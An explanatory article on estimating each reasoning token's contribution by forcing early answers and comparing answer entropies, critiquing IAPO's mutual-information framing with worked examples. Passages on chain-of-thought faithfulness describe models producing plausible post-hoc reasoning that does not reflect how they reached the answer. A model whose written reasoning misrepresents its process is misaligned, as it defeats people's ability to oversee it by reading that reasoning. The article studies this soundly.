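# Estimating how much each reasoning token reduces a model's uncertainty about its answer

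## Reasoning tokens, entropy and forced early answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. To estimate what each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to that working, researchers can interrupt the model, make it answer immediately, and measure how widely its possible answers spread. They then repeat the measurement after one more token. If the answers are less spread out, that token reduced the model's uncertainty about its answer. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to score every token in a model's reasoning.

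### How a reasoning model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding program picks one token from this distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Because the model accepts any text as input, whoever runs it can also insert their own words, and the model will continue from them.

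Reasoning models have had extra training that gives their output a fixed layout. As Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) describe it in *EAT*, the question is followed by a marker that opens the reasoning, many lines of reasoning, a special end-of-thinking token that closes the block, and then the answer. Each token inside the block is a reasoning token. The reasoning often runs past 5,000 tokens, whereas an ordinary model asked to think step by step tends to write a few hundred. A reasoning model normally stops reasoning when it generates the end-of-thinking token, but appending that token by hand ends the reasoning early and prompts a final answer (*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, 2025).

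One reason to care which reasoning tokens matter is that people read a model's reasoning partly to check up on the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that this works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Ideally, information travels from the question through the reasoning to the answer. If the model instead takes a shortcut straight from question to answer, the reasoning has no effect on the answer but may still look plausible. A long passage that never shifts the answer raises the suspicion that the model took such a shortcut.

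Reasoning models also waste tokens. Wang and colleagues forced a model to answer after every line of its reasoning, 128 times per line, and tracked the share of correct answers. That share often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the model's token budget. He and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with one PhD-level volunteer on 20 competition mathematics problems. Both solved all of them, the model in 1,658 words on average and the human in 264. (Their introduction calls these tokens, but they counted words, according to an appendix.) One volunteer and 20 problems are too few to establish a reliable ratio, though it is unsurprising that the model used more words. Several methods already try to stop models sooner. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes two of them: Dynasor, which probes for an answer and checks whether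 it has settled, and DEER, which stops once the model's confidence at a single step meets a criterion.

The same question comes up in training as a problem of assigning credit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, samples several solutions to one question, rewards each, and compares each reward with the group's average. It then gives every token in a solution the same credit. If a correct solution contains one decisive line of algebra and 40 lines of redundant checking, GRPO reinforces all 41 lines equally.

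### Entropy and mutual information

To say that a token reduced uncertainty, one needs a unit of uncertainty. The standard choice is entropy, which goes back to the theory of communication that Shannon (1948) set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, their entropy in bits is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

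where answers of probability zero contribute nothing. Bun (2019), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture notes, motivates the formula through message lengths. A good code gives short strings to likely outcomes, roughly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, and entropy is the average of that length. No code can beat it on average, and some code always comes within one bit of it.

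If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90/10 it is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits, and at complete certainty it is 0. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits.

The next ingredient is conditional entropy. $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after one learns $Z$, averaged over the values $Z$ might take. Conditional mutual information is the further drop from learning one more thing, $X$:

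$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z).$$

Here $Y$ is the model's final answer, $Z$ is the question with the reasoning so far, and $X$ is the next reasoning token. The mutual information is never negative, because on average knowing the next token cannot increase uncertainty about the answer. A particular token can increase that uncertainty, which is partly why a score for a token the model actually wrote is not itself mutual information.

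What makes this measure attractive for reasoning is its chain rule, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* derives by applying the two-variable case over and over. For a question $Q$ and reasoning tokens $X_1, \dots, X_T$,

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_T \mid Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Y; X_t \mid Q, X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}).$$

So the information that the whole reasoning carries about the answer is exactly the sum of one term per token. He and colleagues say they chose the measure for this reason and because it directly captures how much a token contributes to determining the answer.

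The split depends on the order of the tokens, however, so it is easy to read too much into the individual terms. In an example adapted from Bun's three-bit one, two fair coins are flipped, and the answer is "same" or "different". The first flip alone carries no information about the answer, so it gets 0 bits. The second flip, given the first, determines the answer and gets 1 bit. If the flips are written in the other order, their values are swapped. A third token that states the answer gets 0 bits, because the two flips already determine it.

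*IAPO* claims that for any budget of $k$ tokens, keeping the $k$ tokens with the highest conditional mutual information best preserves the information about the answer. This is false in general, and the coins are a counterexample with $k = 1$. The second flip scores highest but is useless on its own, while the third token scores 0 but fully reveals the answer. The chain rule guarantees that the scores add up to the total information about the answer, but each score depends on the tokens that came before, so a high-scoring token may not be informative without them.

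### The procedure

The measurement itself takes four steps.

1. Take a prefix: the question followed by the first $t$ reasoning tokens.
2. Append a postfix, a short text that makes the model answer at once. He and colleagues use the end-of-thinking token followed by a tag that opens an answer field.
3. Read off the model's distribution over forced answers, and compute its entropy, the answer entropy $H_t$.
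4. Subtract it from the answer entropy one token earlier. The token score is $H_{t-1} - H_t$.

$H_0$ is the answer entropy with no reasoning. The model produces each forced answer on a separate copy of the text, so the probe does not affect the reasoning, and the forced answers can be discarded.

For example, a model is asked "What is 17 + 28?" and its reasoning, leaving out punctuation, is "Units make 15 wait carry". The only forced answers with any real probability are 45, which is correct, and 35, which results from forgetting to carry. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

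| $t$ | Token just added | P(45) | P(35) | $H_t$ (bits) | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | |
| 1 | Units | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | make | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.502 |
| 4 | wait | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.722 | −0.253 |
| 5 | carry | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.641 |

Most of the drop happens at "15" and "carry", where the arithmetic is. The word "wait" gets a negative score because, in this made-up case, it hints that a correction is coming and the model becomes less sure. The five scores add up to $H_0 - H_5 = 0.919$ bits.

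### Where the idea came from

Forced early answers began as a test of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) were concerned about post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is already fixed. They had a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant answer questions from eight multiple-choice tasks, and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question, averaging about four sentences each. They cut each piece after every sentence, starting with no reasoning at all, and asked the model: "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" They then counted how often the truncated reasoning led to the same choice as the full version, a method they called early answering.

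The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Lanham and colleagues also summarized each task by the area over the curve of matching answers, which is higher when the answer depends on more of the reasoning. This area was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science set.

This number had surprisingly little to do with whether reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, came second at 0.26, though reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point. HellaSwag, a text-completion task, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, both scored 0.12, but reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by 4.7 points and raised it on MMLU by 3.8. Reasoning can evidently change an answer without improving it, which also matters when interpreting entropy scores.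 Lanham and colleagues also caution that even reasoning that passes the test, and so is not post-hoc, may misrepresent how the model got its answer.

In the same month, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the early answering test to models that split a question into subquestions and answer each one separately. It found that these models needed more of their reasoning before they consistently reached their final answer. But early answering only counts matches with the final answer, so it registers no change if the probability of the model's top answer rises from 51% to 99%. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore scored individual pieces of reasoning with probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks. *LIFT* (2025) restates the truncation test as a drop in log-probability,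 which is the log-probability of the answer given the full reasoning minus its log-probability given only the steps before step $i$. This drop credits step $i$ together with everything after it, whereas a token score isolates one token.

Reasoning models made it almost trivial to force an answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled how long a model thinks with a technique they called budget forcing. To stop the thinking early, they appended the end-of-thinking token, optionally with the words "Final Answer:", so that the model would give its current best answer. To extend it, they replaced the end-of-thinking token with "Wait".

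In another line of work, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, defined the information gain of a reasoning step as its conditional mutual information with the correct answer, which they estimated with a separately trained model. *Think or Not?* (May 2025) combined information theory with forced early answers. It splits reasoning into paragraphs, appends a prompt for the final answer after each one, reads the probabilities of the candidate answers, and computes the drop in entropy, $H_{i-1} - H_i$, which it calls InfoGain. Three months later, Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, also computed entropy drops per step, but used a second model to read the reasoning the first had written. Wang and colleagues simplified the measurement further by taking the entropy of only the first token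 after the end-of-thinking token.

All of these work on steps, lines or paragraphs. The precedent for working on single tokens, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), uses a somewhat different kind of method. It examines GPT-3.5's answers one token at a time. At each position, it substitutes other tokens the model might plausibly have chosen, samples many completions and counts the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common until the 34th token, when the counts shifted abruptly to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), pools counts from neighbouring positions to distinguish such jumps from sampling noise, and also reports changes that take only a single token.

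In those experiments the model goes on reasoning after the probe, so the tally estimates which answer the reasoning will eventually reach. A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if it stopped now, which can be different. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model may be nearly certain to get the product right eventually but could still only guess it if stopped there. He and colleagues took the forced answer and the entropy difference from the step-based work and applied them to every token, to give each token its own credit in training. This requires 2,001 answer entropies for 2,000 tokens of reasoning, while a paragraph-by-paragraph analysis might need only a few dozen.

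## What the difference between two answer entropies measures

He et al. present the token score as an estimate of the conditional mutual information between a token and the final answer. The two match only on average, and only under an assumption about the model's forced answers that probably doesn't hold in practice. The score is still useful, but it measures something closer to progress in a calculation than to information in Shannon's sense.

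### One token against the average

Mutual information is a property of a position in the reasoning. It is the average reduction in answer entropy over every token the model might write next, weighted by each token's probability. A token score covers only the token that the model wrote.

Take a model whose forced answers currently split 90/10 between answers A and B (the numbers are invented). With probability 0.2 its next token is "Wait", after which the forced answers split 50/50. With probability 0.8 its next token is "So", after which every forced answer is A. The answer entropy starts at 0.469 bits. "Wait" raises it to 1 bit and scores −0.531. "So" lowers it to 0 and scores +0.469. The mutual information is the weighted average of the two scores:

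$$0.2 \times (-0.531) + 0.8 \times 0.469 = 0.269 \text{ bits}.$$

Neither token scores 0.269, so a single sampled chain of reasoning gives a value that is either 1.7 times too large or has the wrong sign. Averaging over many samples from the same prefix would fix this, but a chain includes only one sampled token after each prefix.

The definition of conditional mutual information averages the entropy after the token over every token that might come next. *IAPO* instead uses the entropy after the one token in the completion. The formula looks the same either way, so the switch is easy to miss. The single-token entropy is a valid one-sample estimate of the average if the token came from the same model at the same sampling settings, but it is as noisy as one-sample estimates usually are.

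A negative score also doesn't mean that the token did harm. If B is the correct answer, "Wait" raised the probability of a correct forced answer from 10% to 50%, but it still scores −0.531. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes the same effect in how neurons encode stimuli. When a rare stimulus appears, the first weak evidence for it raises the entropy while making the estimate more correct.

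### Entropy drop or divergence

Neuroscientists had run into this problem earlier, when they asked how much a single neural response conveys about what an animal is seeing. A common measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions answer by answer instead of comparing their entropies. If the forced answers have distribution $p$ before a token and $q$ after it, the divergence is

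$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

In coding terms, it is the number of bits per answer that one wastes by keeping a code built for $p$ when the answers now follow $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the token leaves the distribution unchanged. For the two tokens above it gives:

| Next token | Probability | Forced answers after it | Entropy drop (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
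|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 50/50 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| "So" | 0.8 | 100/0 | 0.469 | 0.152 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.269 | 0.269 |

Both measures average to the mutual information, but they rank the two tokens in opposite order. Having the correct average is therefore a weak requirement. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) points out that any weighted average of the two measures also meets it.

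The entropy difference and the divergence disagree most when a model reverses its answer. If one token flips the forced answers from 90/10 to 10/90, the entropy is the same before and after, so the token scores 0, while the divergence is 2.54 bits. This is a serious flaw for anyone looking for the place where a model corrected a mistake. It is somewhat less serious if the reversal takes two tokens and passes through 50/50, because the first token then scores −0.531 and the second +0.531, though the sum is still 0.

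Bezzi describes a case from neuroscience where the entropy drop looks plainly wrong. As a rat runs along a track, one of its neurons fires only at a particular spot, at a rate that varies from one pass to the next. Intuitively, the neuron encodes that spot. But its response is less predictable there than elsewhere on the track, where it is silent, so the spot can be the least informative location by entropy drop, with a value that can even be negative. It is the most informative location by the three other measures Bezzi compares, including divergence.

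The argument for the entropy drop is that the drops from successive tokens sum to the total drop. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, object that under the commonly used definition, the information from successive observations of neural activity does not sum to the total. If forced answers go from 50/50 to 90/10 and back to 50/50, the divergences are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which sum to 1.268 even though the answers end where they began. The entropy drops are 0.531 and −0.531 bits, which sum to 0.

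Deweese and Meister prove that theirs is the only additive definition, and a short argument gives a similar result. Let $F(p, q)$ be any score that depends only on the answer distributions $p$ before a token and $q$ after it. Additivity requires $F(p, r) = F(p, q) + F(q, r)$ for every intermediate $q$. Fix a reference distribution $u$ and write $f(p)$ for $F(p, u)$. Then $F(p, q) = f(p) - f(q)$, so an additive score is a before-minus-after difference in some quantity $f$. If these differences must also average to the mutual information at every position, $f$ can differ from the entropy only by a term linear in the probabilities. If the score also treats all answers alike, that term is constant and cancels, leaving the difference in entropy.

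The drawback is that some scores are negative. An appendix to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports that divergence is the only such measure that is never negative. So no score for single tokens can be both additive and never negative, and the choice depends on whether one wants a running total or a measure of how much the distribution over answers changed.

If the correct answer is known, we can avoid the dilemma by scoring that answer alone. For a single named answer $y$, the quantity $\log_2 q(y)/p(y)$ also adds up along a sequence, as *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) notes for pointwise measures of this kind. "Wait" gets −0.848 bits for answer A and +2.322 for answer B, so the measure shows which way the model moved. *LIFT*'s drop in log-probability has this form. The uniqueness argument doesn't apply to this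 measure because it treats one answer differently from the others, whereas the token score doesn't require choosing an answer.

### The coherence condition

Mutual information involves a single unknown, $Y$. The answer a model would give if stopped after 100 tokens and the answer it would give if stopped after 101 are two different unknowns, which the model produces from two different texts. Subtracting one entropy from the other makes sense as information about one answer only if the two distributions fit together. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the model's next token is $x$. The condition is

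$$P_{t-1}(y) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, P_t(y \mid x),$$

where $P_{t-1}$ is the forced-answer distribution before the token and $P_t(\cdot \mid x)$ is the one after token $x$. In words, the distribution before a token must equal the average of the distributions after it. The "Wait" example meets the condition, since $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9$. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The intuition is that someone who expects to be more confident in A tomorrow, whatever happens in between, ought to be more confident in A today.

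Suppose the forced answers split 50/50 now and will split 90/10 after the next token, whichever token it is. The entropy falls by 0.531 bits, but the token carries no information about the answer, because every possible token would have led to the same split.

The general case splits neatly. Let $p$ be the distribution before the token, $q_x$ the distribution after token $x$, and $\bar q$ the average of the $q_x$ with weights $\pi(x)$. Adding and subtracting $H(\bar q)$ gives

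$$\text{average token score} = \underbrace{H(p) - H(\bar q)}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \sum_x \pi(x) H(q_x)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The second term is the mutual information between the next token and the answer the model would give right after it. Mutual information is never negative. The first term, the drift, is zero when the coherence condition holds and can otherwise have either sign. In the last example, the drift is 0.531 bits and the mutual information is 0. If a 90/10 split became 50/50 whatever token came next, the average score would be −0.531 bits, so it could not be a mutual information.

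Switching to divergence makes this error one-sided but doesn't remove it, because the average divergence exceeds the mutual information by $D(\bar q \,\|\, p)$. One remedy would be to force answers after several likely next tokens, average the answer distributions to get $\bar q$, and report the mutual information and $D(\bar q \,\|\, p)$ separately. That multiplies the number of forced answers by the number of alternative tokens.

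### Do language models meet it?

A forecast of the model's final answer always meets the condition. By the rules of probability, the chance that the model eventually answers A is the average of its chances after each possible next token. The rollouts in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* give this kind of forecast, because the model continues reasoning after the probe. Forced answers are not guaranteed to meet the condition, because each one comes from cutting the reasoning short.

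In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separate the two cases with a proof and then measure the gap. They ran two small reasoning models on competition mathematics problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. Between tokens 2,048 and 4,096, the accuracy of forced answers rose by 8.5 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.0 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the sum of the changes over four intervals, measured on the same chains at the start and end of each interval. If the forced answers had been coherent, the probability of a correct one should not have risen on average. Leaving out chains that finished during an interval makes the comparison slightly less clear, but those chains were disproportionately correct, so including them would be unlikely to cancel the gain.

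Zhou and colleagues measured correctness, not entropy. This hardly matters for deciding whether a model is coherent, because the condition must hold for each answer separately, and a failure for the correct answer is enough to violate it. But their result doesn't measure how many bits of a typical token score are drift.

They also found a violation in the other direction. At 379 points where the smaller model's forced answer was correct, they let the model continue four times from the same prefix, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. They decoded forced answers greedily, always taking the most probable token, so the forced answer at each of these points was correct with certainty, and a martingale that reaches certainty can never leave it. Greedy decoding causes part of this violation because it turns a 60/40 split into 100/0. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations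 kept the correct answer, so the losses all came from the other 31.

Another of their experiments shows that a forced answer can differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 of those points they inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to notice an error and named a wrong answer as correct. Forced answers immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4%. When the model went on reasoning, it finished correct 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The model didn't write that sentence, so this isn't a test of coherence, but it suggests that token scores over such a passage could show a large change that doesn't affect the final answer.

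Researchers had tested language models for the martingale property before, mostly without reasoning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 a sequence of data from a simple known source and had them generate more of it. Data that a model generates itself adds no evidence, so its average prediction should not change. The average held steady over short sequences, but in some settings it drifted over longer ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and recorded the exact probabilities. The average distribution drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for a martingale, as Kim and colleagues say, but not sufficient.

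In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning, which is closer to the case at hand. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers, while a second model rated how strongly the text favoured a position at each stage. They then regressed the change in this rating on its starting value. The slope is zero for a coherent reasoner, but it was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, so beliefs that began high tended to rise more, or fall less, than those that began low. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 10 points higher moves, on average, 1 point further upward in the next step. These ratings measure what the text expresses, and a model's forced answers might change differently.

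*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a more elementary problem. When models were asked for related beliefs in separate conversations, their replies broke basic rules of probability in more than half of 30 scenarios, for almost every combination of model and rule. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, and reasoning brought models' updates much closer to the correct ones in a guessing game.

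None of these experiments compares forced-answer distributions at consecutive tokens. Drift might be too small to detect at any one token and still matter, because token scores add up. A steady drift of 0.0005 bits per token comes to one bit over 2,000 tokens.

### Calculation without new information

This kind of incoherence is not a defect in the model. Zhou and colleagues note that useful computation can violate the condition by making forced answers better on average, and that a forced answer that is always wrong in the same way satisfies it perfectly.

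The question "What is 17 × 24?" already fixes the answer, 408, so the Shannon entropy of the correct answer given the question is 0, and the reasoning carries no further information about it. By the chain rule, the contributions of the individual tokens sum to 0, and since none can be negative, each must be 0. Yet a model forced to answer at once may spread its probability over 398, 408 and 418. Working out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 reduces this uncertainty, so nearly all of its forced answers will then be 408.

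Defining $Y$ as the model's own final answer does not justify treating the large scores on lines of routine calculation as information. If the model samples its tokens, that answer is uncertain in advance, and the tokens do carry information about how the random draws turned out. A slip in the multiplication is informative in this sense. But the mutual information between a token and anything else cannot exceed the token's own entropy. In the previous section's invented example, the token "15" in the sum 17 + 28 scored 0.502 bits. Suppose the model writes "15" there with probability 0.99 and a single alternative with probability 0.01. The entropy of the next token is then 0.081 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.081 bits. With only two possible answers, the average score at that position cannot be below about 0.497 bits, so more than 0.4 bits of it must be drift.

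We would most like to see progress when a model is working through a predictable calculation, but nearly all of the token score can then come from the term that the information-theoretic derivation assumes to be zero. This is the strongest reason to stop calling the score mutual information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a better description. Their starting point is an intercepted message in code. According to Shannon's theory, the encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To a reader who can't, it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a distribution over $Y$. The remaining uncertainty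 is the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

Usable information, or V-information, measures how much the input can improve the prediction: $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted $\mathcal V$, computation can create usable information. Decrypting the message does so, although in Shannon's theory no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with anything. Reasoning about 17 × 24 similarly rewrites what the question already contains into a form from which the model can produce the answer at once.

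For a token in the middle of a chain, the relevant measure is conditional usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines this as the information one variable gives a limited predictor beyond what another variable already provides. Here, the first variable is the next token, the second is the prefix, and the predictor is the model with the postfix attached.

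V-information is an imperfect fit because it scores the probability that a predictor gives to the correct answer, whereas answer entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On a single question, answer entropy is therefore the same whether a confident model is right or wrong. If a model's forced answers split 90/10 and the 10% answer is correct, its answer entropy is only 0.469 bits, but its log loss is 3.32 bits. Averaged over many questions, the two measures are equal if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 90% probability are right 90% of the time.

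The other difference is that a fixed model's average scores can be negative, even when measured against the correct answer. Average V-information can't fall below zero, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer always have the option of ignoring the input. A fixed model doesn't have that option, since it conditions on whatever is in its context, including a token like "Wait". Scores for single examples can be negative in both cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the version of V-information for individual examples drops below zero whenever the model would have done better without the input. The bounds that Xu and colleagues prove on estimation error also apply only to averages over many examples, so they don't limit the error in the score of a single token in one chain.

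### High-scoring tokens on their own

Even if a model's forced answers were coherent and we could compute the mutual information exactly, we could not tell from the scores which tokens to keep. The coin-flip example in the previous section is a counterexample to the top-$k$ rule that He and colleagues endorse, because its highest-scoring token was useless alone. In logic, this example is the operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

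The failure gets worse with more bits. Let the answer be the parity of $n$ random bits, that is, whether the number of 1s among them is odd. The first $n-1$ bits each score 0, and the last scores 1. Any selection that leaves out a bit preserves no information about the answer, so with only these tokens the rule does as well as any other selection of fewer than $n$. But suppose a final token states the parity. That token would be enough by itself, but it scores 0, the same as the first $n-1$ bits, so even when $k$ is larger than 1 the scores give no reason to choose it over them.

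*Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) contrasts XOR with AND, where one false input makes the result false. AND shows how much an input's score depends on the order in which the inputs happen to be read. For two random inputs, the result has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the first input is false, it scores the full 0.811 bits and the second scores 0. If the first is true, it scores −0.189 bits, because the result is now equally likely to be true or false, and the second scores 1 bit whatever its value. In that second case, both inputs are needed to determine the result, even though the first has a negative score.

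Information theorists call the XOR pattern "synergy", because the variables are informative only together, and the repeated answer "redundancy", because the variables carry the same information. Both are common in written reasoning, since intermediate results are often useful only in combination and reasoning models tend to restate their conclusions. The top-$k$ rule would be safe if each token settled a separate part of the answer, so that its contribution didn't depend on the other tokens.

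This problem has a limited effect on *IAPO*, because its training method uses the scores to adjust how much credit each token gets within a complete solution and never selects $k$ tokens. However, the problem invalidates one of the two reasons He and colleagues give for choosing this measure, as well as any plan to shorten a finished chain by deleting its low-scoring tokens.

### Next-token entropy

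Another family of methods uses the entropy of the model's distribution over its next reasoning token instead of forcing an answer. This requires almost no extra computation, since the model already computes those probabilities as it writes. Next-token entropy differs from first-token entropy, which concerns the start of a forced answer. Next-token entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, but the unpredictable part may have no bearing on the answer. In He and colleagues' training experiments, a score based on drops in next-token entropy did worse than the one based on forced answers.

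The theoretical link between the two is an upper bound. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, define the entropy of a reasoning step as the sum of the next-token entropies over its tokens. Their lemma says that for a step $S_j$ and the answer $A$,

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid \text{earlier steps}).$$

A variable can't convey more information than its own entropy, so the left side is at most $H(S_j \mid \text{all other steps})$. Conditioning on fewer steps can't lower that entropy on average, which gives the right side.

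The left side conditions on later steps as well as earlier ones, while a token score conditions only on what came before. Conditioning on all the other steps is better for deciding what to delete. In the plain XOR case, it gives each of the two bits 1 bit of information, which correctly marks both as necessary. If a third step states the result, every step gets 0 because the other two always determine the answer, so any one of the three can be deleted, but not all of them at once.

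The bound shows that a low-entropy step adds little information, but a high-entropy step may add a lot or none. For example, a model that gives "So" and "Thus" a probability of one half each has one bit of next-token entropy, even if the choice makes no difference to the answer. The bound also applies to averages, whereas in practice one sums entropies along the single chain that the model wrote, so the realized values can again differ from the averages. Li and colleagues also propose dividing by the number of tokens in the step, so that long steps don't rank high merely because of their length. This is a sensible heuristic, but the result is no longer an upper bound.

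A calculation such as "17 × 20 = 340" has almost no entropy, so it is almost uninformative in Shannon's sense, but a model may still need to write it to get the product right. Whether low-entropy steps can be removed therefore has to be tested. Li and colleagues replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a skip marker, ended the reasoning, and asked for the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 88.17% accuracy with about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, its accuracy fell from 63.33% to 56.67% and a 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.52% to 58.62%, while a third model gained two points. AIME is a small set, so these differences amount to one or two questions each. Removing high-entropy steps instead hurt accuracy immediately.

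Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give two reasons to be careful with such results. The first is that next-token entropy mixes separate choices. They divide the vocabulary into scaffolding, such as "wait", "thus" and formatting tokens, and content, which is everything else. If $s$ is the probability that the next token is scaffolding, the entropy splits exactly:

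$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}.$$

Here $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether scaffolding comes next, $H^S$ the uncertainty about which piece of scaffolding, and $H^C$ the uncertainty about which piece of content. In a constructed example, the end of a thought has a higher total entropy than a point in mid-calculation, but its content entropy is one-sixteenth as large. Among the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, scaffolding accounted for 26–41% in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, compared with 0–3% in two older model families.

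Scaffolding such as "wait" can change the direction of the reasoning, and you can't tell from next-token entropy alone whether it will. Papamichalis and Ruane also measured the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it, which reached 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) in a distilled reasoning model.

When researchers test pruning by feeding a shortened chain back to a model and asking for the answer, the surviving text often includes a line that states the answer. Papamichalis and Ruane also attribute a quarter to a half of the accuracy in such tests to the model copying that line. After they removed the restated answers, none of the token-scoring methods they compared did better than keeping a random contiguous block of the reasoning. This result covers only methods that score tokens, so it doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who prune whole steps, but Papamichalis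 and Ruane count that study among those that did not remove restated answers before testing.

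## Choosing the text that forces an answer

Answer entropy depends on the postfix as well as on the reasoning before it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, write the entropy as $\mathcal H_q(s)$, where $s$ is the reasoning so far and $q$ is the appended text. Their appended texts, such as "Wait, is that correct?", prompt more reasoning instead of an immediate answer, but the same dependence applies. A token score reflects the model's answer only if the model writes an answer after the postfix, and some models quite often continue reasoning instead.

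### Common postfixes

Most postfixes consist of the end-of-thinking token plus text that narrows what can come next. For example, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gets the letter of a multiple-choice option by opening a JSON field for the model to fill in.

| Text after the end-of-thinking token | Used by | What the next token is |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, or a line break | Wang and colleagues | the first word of a reply, which may be a recap or a heading |
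| a tag that opens an answer field | He and colleagues | the start of the field's contents |
| "The final answer:" | Wang and colleagues | the start of the answer, or formatting in front of it |
| `{"answer": "` | Boppana and colleagues | the letter of an option |
| `[` | Wang and colleagues | the start of a function's name |

If only the end-of-thinking token is appended, the model can open its reply in any way. Suppose every reply ends in 45, but half open with "The" and half with "To". The first-token entropy is 1 bit even though the answer never varies. If every reply opens with "The", the entropy is 0 however unsure the model is about the number. Sampling whole answers avoids both errors but takes much more compute. Adding a phrase also helps, but Wang and colleagues note that even after "Final answer:" the model sometimes summarized its reasoning first.

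A tag works only if the model has learned what belongs inside it. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which are general-purpose assistants without the built-in end-of-thinking token that reasoning models have. Early in training, the tags may have had little more effect on these models than any other unfamiliar text.

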